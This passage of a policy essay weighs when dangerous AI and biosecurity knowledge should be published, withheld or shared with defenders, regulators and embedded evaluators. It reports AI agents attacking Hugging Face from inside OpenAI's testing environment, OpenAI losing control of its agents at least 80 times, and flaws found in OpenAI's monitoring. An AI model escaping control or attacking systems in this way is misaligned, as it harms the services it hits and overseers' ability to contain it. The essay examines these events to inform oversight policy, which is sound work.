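The incident gave people a reason to act, but they responded quickly partly because others had spent years before 2026 arguing about AI danger and developing ideas they could use. METR had spent years learning to test agents before anyone asked it to investigate an attack by hundreds of them. Proposals for coordinated pauses already existed, and many of the employees who signed the letter had presumably heard the case for caution long before July.

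The response was weakest on the speed of development. Investment continued as Anthropic sold shares to the public and xAI raised $20 billion. Trump's government was also optimistic about the same progress that frightened Amodei, the kind of reaction Leake had feared. On the day he signed the accord, Trump ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a change that the White House said captured the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities.

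Some politicians wanted much stronger limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a law to ban superintelligence permanently. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build the technology first.

The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so it was the kind of early, survivable demonstration that might let people coordinate in time. How much time remains is uncertain. Amodei estimated that a far more destructive swarm was six to twelve months away, which means between March and September 2027, though he has an interest in persuading people that the matter is urgent. Democrats, many of whom want new restrictions on AI, take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump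 can veto any bill they pass.

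## Can the useful knowledge be shared without the dangerous part?

METR's report on the Hugging Face attack gave Amodei evidence he could use in public, and readers could understand the report without learning how to build the agents responsible. It fits Krakovna's and Bostrom's advice to publish strategic information and withhold technical information.

The advice works less well when people need technical details to protect themselves. A company can't repair its servers if it hears only that they have a serious weakness. But the description that lets it fix the weakness may also let an attacker exploit it, so whether to share the description depends on whether the company or the attacker would gain more.

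### Who gains more from a publication?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication gives attackers little if they would have discovered the same thing themselves or heard it from each other, or if they can't use it. It most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. A scientific insight therefore helps strong research groups that had nearly found it themselves, published code helps less skilled people, and a finished model helps those who can't afford to train one.

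Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers who are considering publishing a risky paper to ask what rule the whole field should follow. They do not accept the defense that someone else will soon publish the same thing.

Defenders gain from publication if they didn't already know about the danger, a good defence exists, and people can put it in place quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe's examples differ most on the last two conditions.

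| What someone might publish | Is there a good defence? | How fast can it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually a repair, often within weeks | Quickly, through automatic updates |
| A way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key (published in 2003) | Only giving up the master key | Slowly, one building at a time |
| How to make a new virus | Sometimes none, as with HIV, which had no vaccine | Slowly, even if someone finds a treatment |
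| How to enrich uranium, in the 1960s | Almost none | Hardly at all |

A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make nuclear weapons but doesn't help it build better bunkers. If India and Pakistan had both received one in the 1960s, each would have become more able to destroy the other's cities without being better able to protect its own.

### Why software is a poor guide to AI

AI researchers borrowed many of their ideas about publication from computer security, where openness often works well. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that it works equally well for AI. Many harmful uses of AI exploit the way people deal with one another, which a software update can't fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't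 easily be given up.

Some researchers hoped that publishing a model would help others build programs to detect its output. But attackers can use the same detectors to find out which output they miss. When researchers took fake news articles written by Grover, a model built to generate them for research, and removed the ones a detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect. Even with a good detector for fake voices, somebody might have to monitor millions of private calls.

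The defenders are also often large technology companies, whose many AI researchers might find the same weakness without help. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that could be misused would make people less secure in a significant fraction of cases. But they mainly considered deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of publication. A paper that fails their test could still be worth publishing if it helped governments agree on limits.

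### Staged release

The debate they were responding to began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, so it released only a small version at first. It released larger ones in May and August and the largest in November. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the computer security term for telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public.

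Critics used computer security to argue the opposite. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first said such models weren't dangerous. When his team released one, he said they were, and that researchers therefore needed access to guard against misuse. In August, two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of the students pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

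A month may be enough to fix a program, but nobody could repair the public's trust in written text by November, when OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2. OpenAI said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That is weak support for the delay, because the model may have been too poor to be worth misusing. One objection to the delay was that GPT-2's output was too hard to steer for propaganda, but newer models soon began to make steering easier. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging the whole line of research that a paper belongs to, since a harmless model can lead to a harmful one.

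Staged release gives others time to study a model before everyone has it. It achieves little if nobody uses the time to prepare, or if another group releases something similar first.

### When any one group can publish

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why somebody usually publishes dangerous knowledge when several groups have it. Suppose five groups each discover how to make something that would do more harm than good if published. Each judges independently and has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 67%. With ten groups it is 89%.

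Even if no group is selfish or reckless, the one that most overestimates the value of publishing decides for everyone. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it. They thought the good of challenging nuclear secrecy would outweigh the harm of helping other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was too soon to say whether the magazine's staff were wrong.

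Groups can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which may resolve their disagreement. But the groups may not know about each other, and their disagreement may be about whether to share that evidence.

A group that can't consult the others can still correct its own judgement. If it decides to publish and nobody else has, it is probably the most optimistic of the groups that could. It should therefore publish only if the benefits still look large enough after it allows for that optimism. In one version of the model, where each group's error is typically as large as the true value, a single group should act whenever its estimate is above zero. With two groups the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four to 1.

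The groups can also follow an existing law or hold a vote instead of each deciding alone. If the five groups above vote and respect the result, they publish wrongly only when at least three of them make the mistake, which has about a 6% chance of happening. Groups that can't hold a vote can imagine how one would go and act on that result. Bostrom and colleagues found that letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias, though they didn't recommend it.

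The 67% and the 6% both depend on the groups making mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same study, they are wrong together 20% of the time, and voting doesn't help. Shared mistakes may be common in AI, where researchers at different companies read the same papers and know the same people.

A vote can also be unfair from the start if only those able to release a technology take part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people could have developed the technology but stopped because they thought it was harmful. Such a vote would leave out these people, who are the most cautious. A vote among the companies that can train the most powerful AI models would have this flaw.

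### Deference can silence warnings

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves and suggest that the vote could include outsiders, who might well have supported him.

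Bostrom and colleagues also concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its case against deference on the concession about progress. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse doesn't affect everyone who can act alone, because someone who allows for it can often avoid it.

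Requiring everyone's consent creates the same problem in reverse. Suppose five groups know of a danger that the public needs to hear about, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly preferring silence. If any of them can veto the warning, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 67%. A majority vote reduces this to about 6%. People who want to guard against reckless publication should therefore avoid giving every insider a veto, especially if some insiders would lose money or reputation when the warning came out.

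### Warning the defenders first

Biologists have shown that a small group can sometimes warn defenders before telling the public. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for the genes of toxins and pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft used AI to redesign ricin, a poison, so that its genetic sequence looked different but the parts that make it work stayed the same. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that nearly all the redesigned sequences passed the checks at four companies.

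At a workshop that October, a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council told them they probably shouldn't distribute their paper, and they didn't publish it for almost two years. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to repair the software. According to GlobalSpec, the repaired software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. Nobody made the proteins, so we don't know how many would have been poisonous.

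The team also had to choose who to tell. Jake Beal, whose company made some of the screening software, reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to include. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that he compared keeping the secret from such people to putting up a door after they had come in.

This case suited secrecy unusually well. A repair existed, a few companies could apply it, and they had no reason to refuse. Attackers who already knew about the weakness could no longer use it, and others heard of it only after the repair. The same method would be little use against mirror bacteria, because there may be no defence to prepare. The repair also works only at companies that screen orders and install it. In a comment collected by the Science Media Centre, an expert adds that the software mostly looks for known proteins, and that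 dangerous ones that don't exist yet will be harder to predict.

The researchers also found that they couldn't leave out everything dangerous and still convince scientists. *Science* rejected their first paper because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since they wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing the work. If nobody can check a warning, readers have to trust the people who wrote it, and scientists have good reasons not to publish on that basis.

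*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, described a weakness in this screening and a repair, but left out the sensitive data and code. Researchers who want that material must apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, and state their identity and purpose. A committee of experts decides how much each applicant may see, and applicants sign an agreement not to pass it on. IBBIS can release the material to everyone if the danger fades. Microsoft paid for the arrangement in advance so that it can continue indefinitely.

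That satisfied the journal's editors because a qualified sceptic can still check the work. The same arrangement would be harder to use for a warning meant to persuade rival governments, because an American committee might refuse access to Chinese scientists, whose agreement would matter most.

### Giving the strongest tools to defenders

AI companies have tried something similar with models that are good at hacking. Lessons from software apply better here than to most of AI, because the flaws these models find can be repaired. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) explains that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and that the company planned looser limits for members of its Daybreak programme. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI later let Daybreak Red customers use GPT-6 Cyber, which had found 81 previously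 unknown flaws in the web browser Firefox.

OpenAI lets people use the model without releasing the model itself, so that defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. How long defenders have depends on how quickly others catch up. If open models take four months to catch up, as Epoch AI estimated for AI in general, a company that repairs 20 flaws a month (an invented figure) could repair 80 in that time.

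Fixing a software flaw doesn't protect people until they install the fix. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. So defenders who use a powerful model to fix many flaws at once may briefly put hospitals and small firms that update slowly at greater risk. Volunteers who maintain widely used free software also need the best tools, but may be less able to get them than large companies.

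Restricting which customers can use a model does not prevent attacks that the model carries out without a customer. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the two models that attacked Hugging Face were inside OpenAI's own testing environment, and that one was unreleased. There is no good evidence yet on how many attacks restricted access has prevented.

### Telling only the regulator

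Recent laws let companies report dangers to officials without making them public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and to tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The public can't demand to see these reports. From 2027 the office will publish yearly summaries that don't identify the companies.

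New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, which must protect their trade secrets.

These laws keep technical details away from attackers and rivals while letting officials learn about problems that a company might prefer to hide. But the officials still depend largely on what the company tells them, and they need enough expertise to understand it and the authority to act on it. Confidential reports also can't create common knowledge.

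California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. He says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. In the complaint, he describes OpenAI's response to subpoenas as mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of messages. He also argues that the full extent of the risk is unknown because OpenAI hasn't been open, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that every major AI laboratory had found similar behaviour.

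No court has tested these claims, and the case doesn't directly test the reporting law because Bonta sued under public nuisance and unfair competition laws. But it shows how hard a regulator may have to work to get information when a company controls all the records.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider who works inside a company can check its records directly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before a model's release couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on how the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by testing the finished model. Apollo tests AI models for a living and later became one of OpenAI's evaluators, so it benefits if companies accept this argument.

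Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents independent evaluation as a way to share what the company can't publish. Some information about its safety work could help malicious people, and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators see much of this and publish their evidence and conclusions. The public then learns how dangerous the models are without getting the means to copy them.

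By late November 2026, outsiders could compare the published terms of three such arrangements. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives METR's terms at Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms at OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* covers an earlier trial at OpenAI.

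| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | One person from each group for three weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not model architecture or customer data | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved employees | Internal code, documents and some technical staff |
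| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact |
| Can evaluators reveal that something is missing? | Yes, and they can dispute redactions publicly | Yes, and they can explain how it affects their conclusions | No |

The trial is the only one of the three with published results so far. It found the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring described earlier, so the arrangement can help a company improve its security. But OpenAI received a 61-page report while everyone else got a summary, which left other companies less able to check for the same weaknesses.

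In September Altman promised evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI has broken this promise. OpenAI's four groups of evaluators can't read the internal chat system, where employees discuss problems. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk in any depth. An employee who wants to report something managers would rather hide is therefore likely to stay silent. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

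Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it can remove confidential evidence that supports the finding. As with the first DNA paper, readers may then get a warning without the details that would convince them.

### What silence gives away

People can also learn from secrecy when they notice it, as Flerov did when he inferred an American bomb project from the absence of published papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI model in twenty has a dangerous new ability, and that a company publishes test results for 95% of its harmless models and none of its dangerous ones. If a model's results don't appear, a rival can raise its estimate that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 51%. The rival then has evidence that the ability is possible,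 which is the idea hazard Bostrom described.

The company could hide this by withholding half of its results on harmless models too. Missing results would then raise the estimate only to about 10%. But the public would lose half of the harmless reports, which it could have used to follow the technology's progress. One advantage of MIRI's policy of keeping most results private was that nobody could learn much from one more unpublished result.

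Evaluators can show readers where to be suspicious without revealing secrets. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee has told Apollo, Apollo can publicly report that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. In the earlier trial, METR and Redwood couldn't disclose redactions, so readers couldn't tell whether a subject was missing because there was nothing to report or because OpenAI had removed it.

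### Who chooses the people who know?

Every arrangement that limits access needs somebody to decide who gets it. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator could later work for a rival. But choosing evaluators and controlling what they publish also lets a company keep out its toughest critics and hide its failures.

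Anthropic has created three levels of access for evaluators, and only those on the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, started on that level. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after SecureBio had reviewed part of the company's August risk report. An evaluator in that position has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if nobody asks it to soften a finding.

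Money creates a similar problem. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Financial auditing shows why. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned slightly more from Enron for consulting and other work than for auditing. It approved Enron's accounts until shortly before the company collapsed in 2001. The next year, the United States banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

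Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when deciding what to build. METR has asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about what evaluators couldn't see. Companies can refuse all of this while evaluation remains voluntary. A law could let a regulator appoint the evaluators and set their terms, but companies would then have to trust the government with access to their secrets.

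METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If both companies agreed to slow down, METR could in principle confirm to each that the other was keeping its word, without revealing the other's methods. METR would also know better than almost anyone which company was ahead, so both would have to trust it not to disclose that.
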